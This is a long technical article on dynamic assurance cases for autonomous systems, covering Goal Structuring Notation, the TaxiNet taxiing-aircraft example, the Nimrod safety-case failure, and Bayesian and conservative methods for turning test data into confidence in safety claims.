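# Dynamic assurance cases and quantified confidence for autonomous systems

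## What an assurance case is, and what changes when it is dynamic and quantified

An assurance case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a required property in a defined use. Engineers call it a safety case when the property is safety. British operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have to write one, and so does any developer of self-driving vehicles who wants to comply with UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products. In civil aviation, developers mostly win approval by following a demanding process instead. DO-178C, the guideline for airliner software, sets 71 objectives for the most critical code (Rushby 2017, *Assurance and Assurance Cases*). Diemert (2026), in *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*, objects that a rigorous process is only a proxy for a dependable product. HeTextually argues that it cannot be enough where AI has control, because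 developers build AI components very differently from conventional software. Developers who write an assurance case have to state directly why the evidence is good enough.

A dynamic assurance case is one that its owners keep updating after approval, using data from the system in service. They may change the evidence, the argument or the confidence in a claim, which is how strongly the available evidence justifies believing that claim. Many proposals express this confidence as a number so that software can recalculate it as data come in.

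### A small argument in Goal Structuring Notation

The structured argument is the part of the case that breaks a top claim into smaller claims and ties each to evidence. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is the most widely used diagram language for it. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines the notation, and a working group of the British Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) maintains the standard.

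An aircraft that taxis by itself makes a convenient example. Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023), in *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, describe TaxiNet, in which a camera on the wing feeds a neural network. The network estimates how far the aircraft has strayed from the runway centreline and how far its heading is off, and a controller steers on those estimates. A toy argument for such a system, far smaller than a real one, could contain these elements:

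- Goal G1: The aircraft stays within the allowed distance of the centreline while it taxis.
- Context C1, attached to G1: Taxiing by day, in clear or overcast weather.
- Strategy S1, under G1: Argue separately about seeing and about steering.
- Assumption A1, attached to S1: The camera always has a painted centreline in view.
- Goal G2, under S1: The network's estimates are accurate enough to steer by.
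- Solution Sn1, under G2: Test results on recorded camera images.
- Goal G3, under S1: Given accurate estimates, the controller keeps the aircraft within the allowed distance.
- Solution Sn2, under G3: Simulation results for the controller.

A goal is a claim, and G2 and G3 are sub-claims of G1. The strategy describes the reasoning that joins them. A solution is a reference to an item of evidence. Context gives the conditions under which the author makes the claim, and an assumption is a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported. Solid arrows run from each claim to its support, and hollow arrows run to its context and assumptions. Loops are forbidden, so no claim can end up supporting itself.

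Placing G2 and G3 under G1 commits the author to the strong claim that G1 is true if both G2 and G3 are. A1 applies to the whole argument under S1, because the standard applies an assumption attached to a strategy to everything below it. If the centreline disappears, that whole argument can no longer be relied on, however good the test results are. The notation only makes such commitments visible. SCSC warns that using GSN "does not establish the truth" of an argument.

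### Where the method came from

A series of major accidents did much to prompt safety arguments of this kind. In 1988 the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea exploded and collapsed, killing 167 workers. After the disaster, there were calls for designers and operators to set out a systematic argument that their installations were safe. A long prose report can contain such an argument, but readers struggle to find which evidence supports which claim.

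The philosopher Stephen Toulmin had already described the parts of an everyday argument. A speaker offers data to support a claim, and a further statement, the warrant, justifies the step from the data to the claim. Researchers at the University of York drew heavily on Toulmin when they began GSN in the early 1990s, and Tim Kelly developed it there in his doctoral thesis. Over the same period, Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield devised the claims-argument-evidence notation, which has a separate node for the reasoning that connects a claim to its support. GSN's strategy element serves a similar purpose but is optional.

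Habli, Alexander and Hawkins observe in *Safety Cases* that proponents have defended safety cases with explicit theory, such as Toulmin's, and with plausible, common-sense arguments. Neither is evidence that writing a safety case prevents accidents.

### What the diagram leaves open

A reader can trace G1 down to the test results in Sn1, but the diagram doesn't show how strongly those results support G1. It would have the same shape whether Sn1 referred to a hundred images from one sunny afternoon or a hundred thousand from every season. The SCSC standard leaves that judgement to the reader. Its 2021 version lets authors attach a separate argument for why a particular step deserves confidence, but that argument is also in words, and the reader has to weigh it too.

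The crash of Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, is the standard example of how badly that judgement can go wrong. On 2 September 2006 the aircraft caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan when leaking fuel met a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturers had finished a safety case for the Nimrod eighteen months earlier, after nearly four years' work and at a cost of more than £400,000.

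Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, recalls in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that 40% of the risks in the case, including the fatal one, were still open or not properly mitigated when it was signed off. The case did not address the lack of a fire suppression system in a bay where fuel lay close to very hot pipework. Nobody at the Nimrod's home base had helped to write it, and few there knew it existed.

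The inquiry's report, *The Nimrod Review*, traced much of this to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, in a passage that London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance* quotes. This is confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already believes. Nancy Leveson, probably the best-known critic of safety cases, makes the same criticism of the approach in general, and *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) shows how closely her criticisms match Haddon-Cave's. Haddon-Cave warns that GSN itself "can become a self-fulfilling prophesy". An author who starts from the box "the system is safe" and works downwards has a strong incentive to fill in the boxes beneath it.

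It is tempting to think that numbers from operating data would have cured the problem. I doubt the Nimrod record supports that.

Thirty years of successful flying would have raised any such figure. The fuel leaks of the 1970s and 1980s, which caused no alarm at the time, would have lowered it only if somebody had chosen to count them.

Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases invaluable. He wanted the services to write their own, with front-line crews and maintainers taking a major part. He also wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" so that authors would stop assuming safety from the start. Another remedy is to record reasons to doubt a claim, called defeaters, next to the claim itself.

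### When an approved case goes out of date

Haddon-Cave also complained that safety cases sit on shelves once they are finished. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, written in the early years of GSN, had already set out a tool-supported process for working out which parts of a case a new challenge affects. Even so, Diemert finds that most organisations kept treating the case as a one-off document for the end of a project.

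Denney and colleagues summarise the reasoning behind that habit: if an owner has to change the argument after operation begins, the argument was never valid. This standard is reasonable for a system whose behaviour its designers can specify in full, but learned components make it much harder to meet. In *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues point out that any design-time guarantee rests on assumptions about how such components will behave in environments they have not encountered, and that events during operation can violate those assumptions.

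TaxiNet's developers trained its network in clear and overcast weather. In demonstrations, the aircraft encountered a runway intersection with no centreline and, in other conditions, shadows and an obscured line. Assumption A1 in the toy argument would have been false at that intersection, even though the approved diagram had not changed. Software releases and changes in the surroundings can also undermine a case without changing its diagram.

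### The 2015 proposal

Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli named the dynamic safety case in their 2015 paper, *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*. Using an aviation example, they wanted operators to manage safety proactively instead of waiting for an accident to expose a bad assumption. Their principles were to recompute confidence and revise the reasoning while the system is in service, to make the case formal enough for software to process, and to divide the work between automation and people.

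The proposal has a cycle of four steps. Engineers identify the sources of uncertainty in the case, such as A1. They monitor the system and its surroundings for data that bear on those uncertainties. For TaxiNet, a detector could flag camera images unlike the training images. They analyse the data and update their confidence in the affected claims, here G2. Then they respond, perhaps by stopping the aircraft, and later by retraining the network or narrowing the conditions in C1.

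This outline is clear enough, but it left most of the engineering undone. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) criticises the foundational work for not explaining how to define the monitors, link a violation to the safety case or respond to one. Later researchers have tended to address part of the cycle. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026), for example, covers the identify and analyse steps.

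Some later work also shifts the focus away from the diagram. In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, Denney and Pai (2024) attach measurements of safety performance mainly to the safety architecture, a model of how hazards lead to accidents and which safeguards are meant to prevent them. The structured argument is then one of several parts of the safety case. On a slide in their 2023 talk, Denney and colleagues describe the purpose of the risk model as "insight, not numbers".

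### Updates during a mission and between missions

"Dynamic" covers two activities that run on very different clocks. Denney and colleagues call them the inner loop and the outer loop.

The inner loop runs during a mission. While the aircraft taxis, software forecasts how far it may actually be from the centreline, computes the probability that it will stray too far, and can trigger a contingency action. There is no time for people to review each decision, so engineers must settle the calculation and the permitted responses in advance. Usually only the confidence changes and the argument stays the same. *Design-time Specification of Dynamic Modular Safety Cases* (Mirzaei, Cârlan and colleagues, 2022) lets the argument change too, for systems such as fleets of factory robots that can recombine their functions in too many ways to check beforehand. It divides the safety case into modules that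 mirror those functions, so that software can reassemble and re-evaluate the argument for each new configuration.

The outer loop runs between missions or software releases. Engineers compare operating records with what the case led them to expect, often using safety performance indicators, measurements with a threshold tied to a claim. Diemert describes a rail project, safe.trAIn, in which the development pipeline adds new test evidence to the case for each version and an independent authority assesses it, concentrating on the latest changes. People working in the outer loop can question the model itself, whereas software in the inner loop can react only to what its designers thought to monitor, which is a serious limit if nobody foresaw the danger.

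### Prior, posterior and two kinds of uncertainty

Rushby quantifies confidence as a subjective probability, a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how strongly a person believes a claim, given the reasons for it. A fixed rule updates this number when new data arrive.

Take some invented numbers for TaxiNet. After reviewing the design and the tests, an assessor puts the probability that the system has no dangerous fault at 0.9. This is the prior, the belief held before the new data. The assessor also supposes that a faulty system would stray too far on 1 run in 100, and that a fault-free one never would. The aircraft now completes 100 runs without straying. A fault-free system was certain to manage this. A faulty one had a probability of 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 0.37. Bayes' rule weights each possibility by how probable it made the data:

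(0.9 × 1) ÷ (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.37) ≈ 0.96

The result is the posterior, the belief after the data, and it can serve as the prior for the next batch of runs. A single run that strayed too far would reduce the posterior to zero. The prior in this example covers just two possibilities. Analysts can also use a probability distribution over a range of failure rates, though Rushby cautions that such a prior may be hard to obtain and to justify to a certifier. The runs must also resemble the future operation, so a hundred taxi runs in flat light are poor evidence of how the system will perform when there are shadows.

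The example contains two kinds of uncertainty. If the system is faulty, nobody can predict which run will go wrong, and further testing would not change that. This chance variation is called aleatoric uncertainty. The system either has the fault or it doesn't, but the assessor doesn't know which. This lack of knowledge is called epistemic uncertainty, and more evidence can reduce it.

A confidence figure is often misread as a failure rate. At a confidence of 0.96, the aircraft's chance of straying on the next run is about 1 in 2,500, which is the remaining doubt, 0.04, multiplied by the 0.01 failure rate of a faulty system. Someone who misreads the figure would expect the aircraft to stray on 4 runs in 100. Diemert has watched accomplished engineers make this mistake, and admits that he made it himself when he first met these methods.

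## Choosing which claims get a number and what the number measures

A confidence figure and a failure rate are different quantities. The taxiing aircraft example involves a third, the risk of an accident, and distinguishing all three requires a fuller description of the system.

### The taxiing aircraft

*Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) describes this unmanned aircraft in more detail. Its wing camera points towards the nose and sends colour images of 360 by 200 pixels to a neural network with about 100 layers and more than two million adjustable parameters. The network's two estimates are the cross-track error, measured from the nose wheel, and the heading error. A conventional controller with no learned parts steers the aircraft.

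The aircraft should stay within 2 m of the centreline. The researchers' industrial partners set the performance objectives by asking professional pilots.

All the experiments took place in a commercial flight simulator, where the aircraft's true position is always available for comparison. One version of the network, trained only on clear-weather images, did very badly under an overcast sky at 12:15 p.m. When the aircraft was more than 2 m off the line, the network's estimate showed this only 1% of the time.

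### Three quantities

The probability that the aircraft is within 2 m of the centreline describes how the system behaves. Asaadi and colleagues use the term "assurance measure" for a computed probability, like this one, that a stated property holds. In one simulated test, their run-time model computed a probability of about 95% for a single moment. The share of taxi runs in which the aircraft never crosses the 2 m limit could be very different.

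A degree of belief is how strongly a person accepts a claim or a step in the argument. An assessor might be 80% sure that the simulated images resemble what the camera will see on a real runway. Nobody can check that 80% the way the researchers could check the aircraft's computed position against its true one. The researchers make a similar distinction when they criticise earlier confidence methods, which rated the argument instead of the system and were hard to validate because they relied on subjective data. People call both this belief and a model's probability "confidence", which is confusing because an assessor can have little belief in a model that gives a 95% probability.

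The accident risk is the risk of running off the side of the runway, so the limit is half the width of the pavement. Denney and Pai use an example target of one such overrun per million taxi operations, and their accident-risk model also accounts for severity. An aircraft that crosses the 2 m line has not yet had an accident, because emergency braking may still stop it. The researchers had their model forecast about two seconds ahead, based on how long the aircraft would take to leave the runway after crossing that line.

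Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give a formula that connects belief in an argument to risk:

R = P × R₁ + (1 − P) × R₂

P is the assessor's confidence that the argument is correct, R₁ is the risk if it is, and R₂ is the risk if the assessor cannot rely on the argument at all. Suppose that R₁ meets the target of one overrun per million operations, that R₂ is one per thousand, and that the assessor is 99% confident. These figures are invented, apart from the target. They give:

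(0.99 × 0.000001) + (0.01 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000011

The overall risk is eleven times the target, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% doubt about the argument. The assessor would have to be 99.9% confident in the argument to bring the total down to two per million. Someone reviewing a written argument probably could not tell 99% from 99.9%.

### Reasons for adding numbers

The software on a moving aircraft needs a value it can compare with a threshold. Asaadi and colleagues argue that any confidence update meant for a machine must be in a form the machine can compute. On the taxiing aircraft, software uses the assurance measure to decide whether to continue, slow down or stop.

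Putting numbers on claims also shows how small doubts add up. A reviewer who judges only whether each claim is true cannot record that she is less sure of one than of the rest. If a top claim needs 20 independent claims to be true and she is 99% confident in each, the probability that all 20 are true is about 82%. Bloomfield and Rushby now consider plain multiplication too pessimistic for most arguments, but they still recommend it for finding places that need another look.

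*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) also calls for numbers to inform decisions about cost. A team might replace a strict measure of test coverage with a weaker one because the software is less critical. The paper argues that the assurance argument remains sound after this change, but confidence in it should fall. A graduated measure lets the team judge whether the saving was worth the loss of confidence.

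A third use is to compare the current risk with an approved baseline. To get more aircraft through a runway, an operator might let each one stray for longer before switching off the neural network. If nothing goes wrong, the operator may relax another safeguard. Denney and Pai use the term "practical drift" for the resulting gradual rise in risk while no accidents occur. They divide the current estimate of accident probability by the approved one, and a ratio above 1 means the risk has grown.

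They concede that people may reasonably distrust absolute figures for very rare accidents, and regard the ratio as a step towards avoiding the problem. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) similarly argues that comparative judgements are useful even if the method cannot produce a reliable absolute figure for the top claim. This defence is fair for errors that cancel out of the ratio, such as one that doubles both estimates. But a hazard that the analysts left out of the model adds the same unknown amount to both the old risk and the new one, so it does not cancel out.

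Expressing confidence in words can also cause problems, because people may interpret the same phrase differently. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, decision-makers interpreted "fair chance" differently, and Bloomfield and Rushby cite this as a case where vagueness contributed to a major failure.

### Reasons against

Before the *Challenger* disaster, engineers had serious worries about how the space shuttle's O-ring seals would behave in the cold, but they expressed these worries in words. Managers relied on numerical risk estimates that understated the uncertainty.

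Some claims, such as "All hazards have been identified", have no failure data. A list of 40 hazards looks the same whether the analysts missed none or five, and a missed hazard may leave no trace until it causes an incident. An assessor can still assign the claim a confidence of 0.95, but that figure is not based on observations.

People can also draw the wrong conclusion from good data. During the Second World War, the US Army Air Force counted the bullet holes in aircraft that had returned from combat. There were 1.73 per square foot on the fuselage and 1.11 on the engines, which seemed to favour putting armour on the fuselage. The statistician Abraham Wald advised armouring the engines instead, because aircraft with heavy engine damage had not come back to be counted. The figures were right, and measuring more precisely would not have exposed the mistake. Bloomfield and Rushby use the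 story to separate a claim about what somebody measured from a claim about what the measurement means.

Practitioners' main complaints about quantifying confidence are the extra effort and the lack of guidance on producing and interpreting the numbers, according to *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026). In published tests, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway got implausible results from all 12 quantification methods they examined.

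These objections are much stronger against claims that nobody can observe failing, so it makes sense to decide by type of claim which ones get a number. They aren't a good reason to stop measuring how far an aircraft strays from a painted line.

### A selection procedure

An author can sort most claims into four groups by asking what observation would show each claim to be false.

A claim can have a probability based on data if people or instruments can observe success and failure. "The aircraft stays within 2 m of the centreline" meets this condition once the author has specified the operating conditions and whether the probability covers a moment, a taxi run or a year. "The network's estimates are accurate enough" also needs a tolerance. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2019) had no accuracy requirement for the network, so it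 reports the distribution of the network's error instead of a probability that the network is accurate enough. Showing that the network is accurate would not establish the claim about the aircraft, because the controller could still steer badly and let the aircraft stray.

Whoever writes the case must also decide whether to put the number inside the claim. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) contrasts an absolute claim, such as "there are no deadlocks", with a probabilistic one, such as 95% confidence that reliability is better than 99.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend putting the probability inside the claim when the case has to meet an explicit figure. If the purpose is only to compare arguments, a degree of belief can be stated outside the claim.

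Suppose the claim is "the aircraft is within 2 m with a probability of at least 95%" and the model computes 97%. Asaadi and colleagues would then set the assurance measure to 1, because the claim is true according to the model. Bloomfield and Rushby would still allow an assessor to attach a degree of belief to the claim. Their approach seems safer here, because a measure of 1 can't reflect any doubt about the model.

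**Completeness.** A claim that a list is complete should not get a probability that looks as if it came from data. Bloomfield and Rushby treat "all hazards have been identified" as a side-claim, a condition that must hold before the argument can go hazard by hazard. They would support it with evidence that the analysts diligently applied a well-accepted method. If a calculation needs a figure, the author should label it as expert judgement. A new hazard found in service is direct evidence against the claim, and the owner should reopen the analysis instead of slightly lowering the probability.

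A process claim, such as "The team tested the controller against every written requirement", describes what people did and can be checked against records. It may well contain a number, such as the percentage of the code that the tests exercised. That number measures the work rather than the probability that the controller is safe, so 100% coverage does not justify 100% confidence. Inferring from the coverage that the software contains no unreachable code needs its own justification, and the assessor should record any doubt about that inference.

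Every computed probability depends on modelling assumptions. Denney and Pai, for example, assume that the aircraft's tests are representative of real operations, and expect the assurance case to supply the argument and evidence for this. Assumptions should be tested where data allow. Otherwise, the person writing the case can state the assumption with the result, as in "95%, provided that the test images are representative", or estimate belief in the assumption and include it in the figure. Herd and colleagues offer both options. The second gives a single number but makes the condition easier to forget.

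A raw count can reveal little about an assumption, as an example with traffic cones shows. In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, a detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106. The researchers turned these counts into a subjective opinion, which divides confidence in a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. The uncertainty was only 0.0008 because the sample was large. They then increased it by hand because they didn't know enough about the quality of the dataset. Counting more cones from the same dataset would have lowered the original figure further without resolving their doubt about the quality of the data.

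### Addition or replacement

For the taxiing aircraft, Asaadi and colleagues used quantified assurance alongside the structured argument, not as an alternative to it. They mainly compute measures for properties that "can be reasonably and feasibly quantified", and they keep the argument because its main purpose is to convince people. The argument also helps to decide what to compute, since the properties that need a measure come from its claims.

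Denney and Pai describe the relationship between an argument and its safety measurements mathematically, using two operations. One extracts the measurements from an argument, and the other builds a skeleton argument around a set of measurements. Building a skeleton from a set of measurements and then extracting them must return the same set. But extracting the measurements from a full argument and rebuilding it may lose reasoning that no measurement captures, such as the case for treating the tests as representative.

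Herd and colleagues would quantify much more. They give a subjective opinion to every goal, item of evidence and assumption, and to the reasoning that links them. Each step of support needs two opinions, one on whether the conclusion holds if its premise is true and one on whether it holds if the premise is false. The toy argument for the taxiing aircraft, with two items of evidence, one assumption and three steps of support, would need ten opinions to calculate a result. Herd and colleagues rely on experts to supply the figures where counts are missing. They admit that the burden grows with the argument and that the method still needs a lot of expert involvement. However, they keep the GSN diagram and run the calculation on it.

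Bloomfield and Rushby identify three examples of work that replaces the explicit assurance argument with a Bayesian belief network, by Guo, by Hobbs and Lloyd, and by the partners in the SERENE project. Such a network is a diagram of uncertain statements in which conditional probabilities describe how each depends on others. It can represent a dependence between two claims that an ordinary structured argument leaves out, for instance when both rest on the same test specification. But a conditional probability doesn't show why the dependence holds, and a reviewer needs to know that to challenge it. Bloomfield and Rushby use these networks only to study dependencies in an argument that people have already written and judged sound.

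## Turning test and field data into a probability that a claim holds

When people or instruments can observe a claim's failures, as with "The detector finds at least 95% of traffic cones", the simplest data are counts. To turn counts into a probability that the claim holds, an assessor needs a prior, a model of how the data arise, and Bayes' rule. The arithmetic is easy, and most of the difficulty comes from the prior and the model.

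### From counts to a distribution

Let x be the unknown probability that the detector finds a cone. Assume that x is the same for every cone and that finding one cone does not change the chance of finding the next. A particular sequence of r successes and s failures then has the probability

x^r × (1 − x)^s

The assessor also needs a prior over all the possible values of x. The usual choice is a beta distribution, because its density has the same algebraic form:

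x^(α − 1) × (1 − x)^(β − 1), times a constant

The numbers α and β set the shape of the Beta distribution. Beta(1, 1) is flat, so every detection rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. Larger values concentrate the distribution around its mean, α ÷ (α + β).

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of the data, so the exponents add:

x^(α + r − 1) × (1 − x)^(β + s − 1), times a constant

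The posterior is also a beta distribution, Beta(α + r, β + s), so the assessor only has to add the number of successes, r, to α and the number of failures, s, to β. The posterior mean, (α + r) ÷ (α + β + r + s), is the probability that the detector finds the next cone.

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* reports 2,334 cones found and 106 missed. With a flat prior, these counts give the posterior Beta(2335, 107). Its mean is 2,335 ÷ 2,442, or 0.956, and about 95% of the distribution lies between 0.948 and 0.964.

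To find the probability that the claim holds, the assessor adds up the part of the posterior in which the claim is true, rather than taking the mean. About 0.93 of this posterior lies above a detection rate of 95%, but only about 0.18 lies above 96%. The 2,440 cones therefore give fairly good support to "at least 95%" but count against "at least 96%".

Counting failures also discards the size of each error. An aircraft 2.1 m from the centreline and one 20 m from it each count as one failure. Asaadi and colleagues used a Gaussian process to get the error distribution for the taxiing aircraft's network. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole curves instead of single numbers. It is more flexible than a beta distribution but takes more computing.

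### The same counts as a subjective opinion

A subjective opinion is another way to write down a beta distribution. It needs a base rate a, the probability the assessor would give before seeing any data, and a prior weight W, which is the number of imaginary observations that the prior is worth. Setting α = aW and β = (1 − a)W turns the posterior mean into

(r + aW) ÷ (r + s + W)

This splits into r ÷ (r + s + W) and a × W ÷ (r + s + W). The first part comes from observed successes and the second from the base rate. Subjective logic, the calculus for such opinions, gives the parts names:

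- Belief = r ÷ (r + s + W)
- Disbelief = s ÷ (r + s + W)
- Uncertainty = W ÷ (r + s + W)

Belief, disbelief and uncertainty add up to one, and belief + a × uncertainty equals the mean of the Beta distribution. With W = 2 and a = 0.5, the prior is the flat Beta(1, 1).

For the cones, the denominator is 2,334 + 106 + 2 = 2,442, which gives a belief of 0.956, disbelief of 0.043 and uncertainty of 0.001. If the detector had found 22 cones and missed one, the raw success rate would have been almost the same, but belief would be 0.88, disbelief 0.04 and uncertainty 0.08. Unlike the success rate alone, these three values show the difference between a small sample and a large one.

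*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* attaches this opinion to a claim about the model's performance, but 0.956 is the rate at which the detector finds cones, not the probability that the claim holds. If the requirement were to find 99% of cones, the data would almost rule out the claim, and the formula would still return a belief of 0.956. To calculate belief in the claim, an author has to set the required rate first and then find the posterior probability that the true rate is above it.

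### How much testing a rare failure needs

For serious failures the assessor hopes to count none at all. A system that fails with probability p on each trial gets through n trials cleanly with probability (1 − p)^n. Suppose the assessor wants a system as bad as p to have only a 5% chance of a clean record. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. Statisticians call this 95% confidence that the failure probability is below p. Strictly, it describes how rarely a bad system would pass the test, which is different from the probability that this system is good. Switching to Bayes with a flat prior hardly changes the amount of testing, however. When Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, compared the two calculations for road vehicles,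 the answers differed by one mile.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the rule to road deaths. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles that Americans drove. Self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. To estimate a death rate of that size to within 20%, the same fleet would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years.

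A company with thousands of cars in service could cover 275 million miles much sooner, but by then the public would already be riding in them. The miles would also count fully as evidence only if the software and the driving conditions had stayed much the same.

Testing is even harder in aviation, where a common requirement for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. The rule then requires about 3 billion failure-free hours, which would take a thousand aircraft more than 340 years of continuous flying. The requirement is not excessive, since it still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure among 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*.

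They reached a similar conclusion about testing by another route. Starting from a prior meant to express complete ignorance, they worked out the probability that a system with t₀ failure-free hours behind it will survive another t hours:

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

A billion hours without failure therefore give only a 50% chance of another billion without failure. They argued that better statistical methods cannot make up for having so little evidence.

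Some later writers read the paper as setting a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, beyond which nobody could justify a claim. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reject that reading because the limit depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it. They add that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests possible. The doubt is then whether the simulator and the software that judges each result can be trusted.

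### Conservative Bayesian inference

Testing can support a strong claim in a reasonable time only if the assessor starts with a strong prior. Littlewood and Strigini accept this but insist that the prior needs a scientific foundation. In an assurance case, the natural place to look for that foundation is the structured argument, which may contain evidence such as a proof about a simple emergency-stop function or a record of how carefully the team worked.

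An assessor's reasons for believing a system is safe rarely justify a complete probability distribution. The assessor might be able to defend "I am 90% confident that the failure probability is at most 1 in 100,000". But a beta distribution chosen to match this statement also assigns exact probabilities to every other range of failure probabilities, with no evidence for them. When nobody has seen a failure, these unsupported assumptions can determine the calculated confidence in the claim.

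*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) laid the foundation for conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only the part of the prior that the argument supports. Infinitely many complete priors are consistent with this partial prior, and the method finds the one that gives the least confidence in the claim.

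Suppose the argument gives prior confidence t that the failure probability is at most e. The claim is that it is at most p, where p is larger than e, and the system then completes n trials without failing. A clean record is more probable the lower the failure probability is. The least favourable prior therefore places all of t exactly at e, the worst value that still counts as meeting the goal. It places the remaining 1 − t just above p, where the claim is false but a clean record is as probable as it can be. Bayes' rule then gives a lower limit on confidence in the claim:

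t(1 − e)^n ÷ [t(1 − e)^n + (1 − t)(1 − p)^n]

Take e = 0.00001, p = 0.0001 and n = 10,000. Then (1 − e)^n is about 0.905 and (1 − p)^n about 0.368. With t = 0.9, the limit is

(0.9 × 0.905) ÷ (0.9 × 0.905 + 0.1 × 0.368) ≈ 0.96

With t = 0.5, it is only 0.71. To reach 95%, the first assessor needs about 8,300 failure-free trials and the second about 32,700. The 3 ÷ p rule gives 30,000, so only a good argument reduces the testing needed, and it does so by a large amount.

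*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to self-driving cars, and the 2020 paper extended it. In its main example, the developer aims for cars a hundred times safer than human drivers, and the assessor wants 95% confidence that they are at least as safe as human drivers. The assessor needs 69 million miles without a death if already 90% sure that the developer met the goal, and 476 million if only 10% sure. RAND's figure was 275 million.

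A prior of 0.9 is a very strong assumption for such a goal. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simulation, verification of the simpler safety subsystems, and the record of similar systems. That record is not enough by itself. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for development methods in which an assessor who starts in ignorance and sees n successes in n projects should expect the next to succeed with probability (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). Eight successes in eight projects would justify 0.9, but confirming from driving alone that just one of the eight met the hundredfold goal would take about 27.5 billion miles without a death. The prior therefore has to come mainly from engineering arguments, and assessors must use judgement to put a number on them.

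The method is therefore conservative only about what the assessor left unstated. It uses t and e as given, so if t is too high, the resulting confidence will be too high. No amount of failure-free driving can support a claim stricter than e, because the assessor did not say how probable rates below e are.

After 43 deaths, a classical test of the claim that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers needs about 5 billion miles, while conservative Bayesian inference with the 90% prior needs 79 billion.

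Software updates and new locations also require more test miles. Suppose one version has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the assessor is 99% sure that its successor is no worse. The successor needs a further 19 million miles without a death to support the same claim. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it needs 170 million, which is more than the 69 million needed when starting afresh with the original 90% prior. Zhao and colleagues attribute this apparent paradox to a weaker starting point, since the assessor now assumes only that the new version is probably no worse than the old one and has dropped the separate 90% confidence that it meets the developer's goal.

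### What "conservative" leaves out

The least favourable prior depends on the question. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives a general solution for the probability that software handles its next m demands without failing. The least favourable prior for that question differs from the one for a limit on the failure probability. An assessor who reuses the least favourable prior from one question to answer the other can therefore be too optimistic.

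The level of detail in the records also affects an assessor's confidence. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that can block a self-driving car's planned move. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger, but a coarse log may record only that it failed. After one failure in such a log, enough further operation without failure restores the assessor's confidence to 95%.

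The result can be very different if the log records the type of failure and the assessor has assumed a minimum for the total failure probability but not for each type. The least favourable prior may then assign zero probability to a good monitor making the kind of error that has just occurred, so one such error rules out a good monitor and no amount of failure-free running restores confidence. If the assessor can justify a tiny minimum for each type, confidence can recover, though in one example this takes about a thousand times as much running as estimated from the coarse log.

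The drop to zero is hard to take literally, since few engineers believe that a good monitor could never raise a false alarm. It mostly results from how little the assessor had assumed. The comparison is still a useful warning, because the calculation on the coarse log looked cautious but gave the more optimistic result.

Salako and Muhammad also relax the assumption that trials are independent. If the assessor allows any chance that trials are dependent, confidence at first rises as failure-free trials accumulate but later falls towards zero, because a very long run without failures may only mean that easy conditions persisted.

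### When failures depend on conditions

Using a single failure probability assumes that conditions don't affect the failure rate, or that the mix of conditions stays the same. Suppose a pedestrian detector misses 90 of 9,000 people by day (1%) and 100 of 1,000 at night (10%). Pooling the counts gives 190 misses in 10,000, or 1.9%. The beta posterior is narrow, from about 1.6% to 2.2%, and that range contains neither the day rate nor the night rate.

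Now suppose that the vehicle goes into service as a taxi and meets half its pedestrians after dark. The miss rate in service will be

(0.5 × 1%) + (0.5 × 10%) = 5.5%

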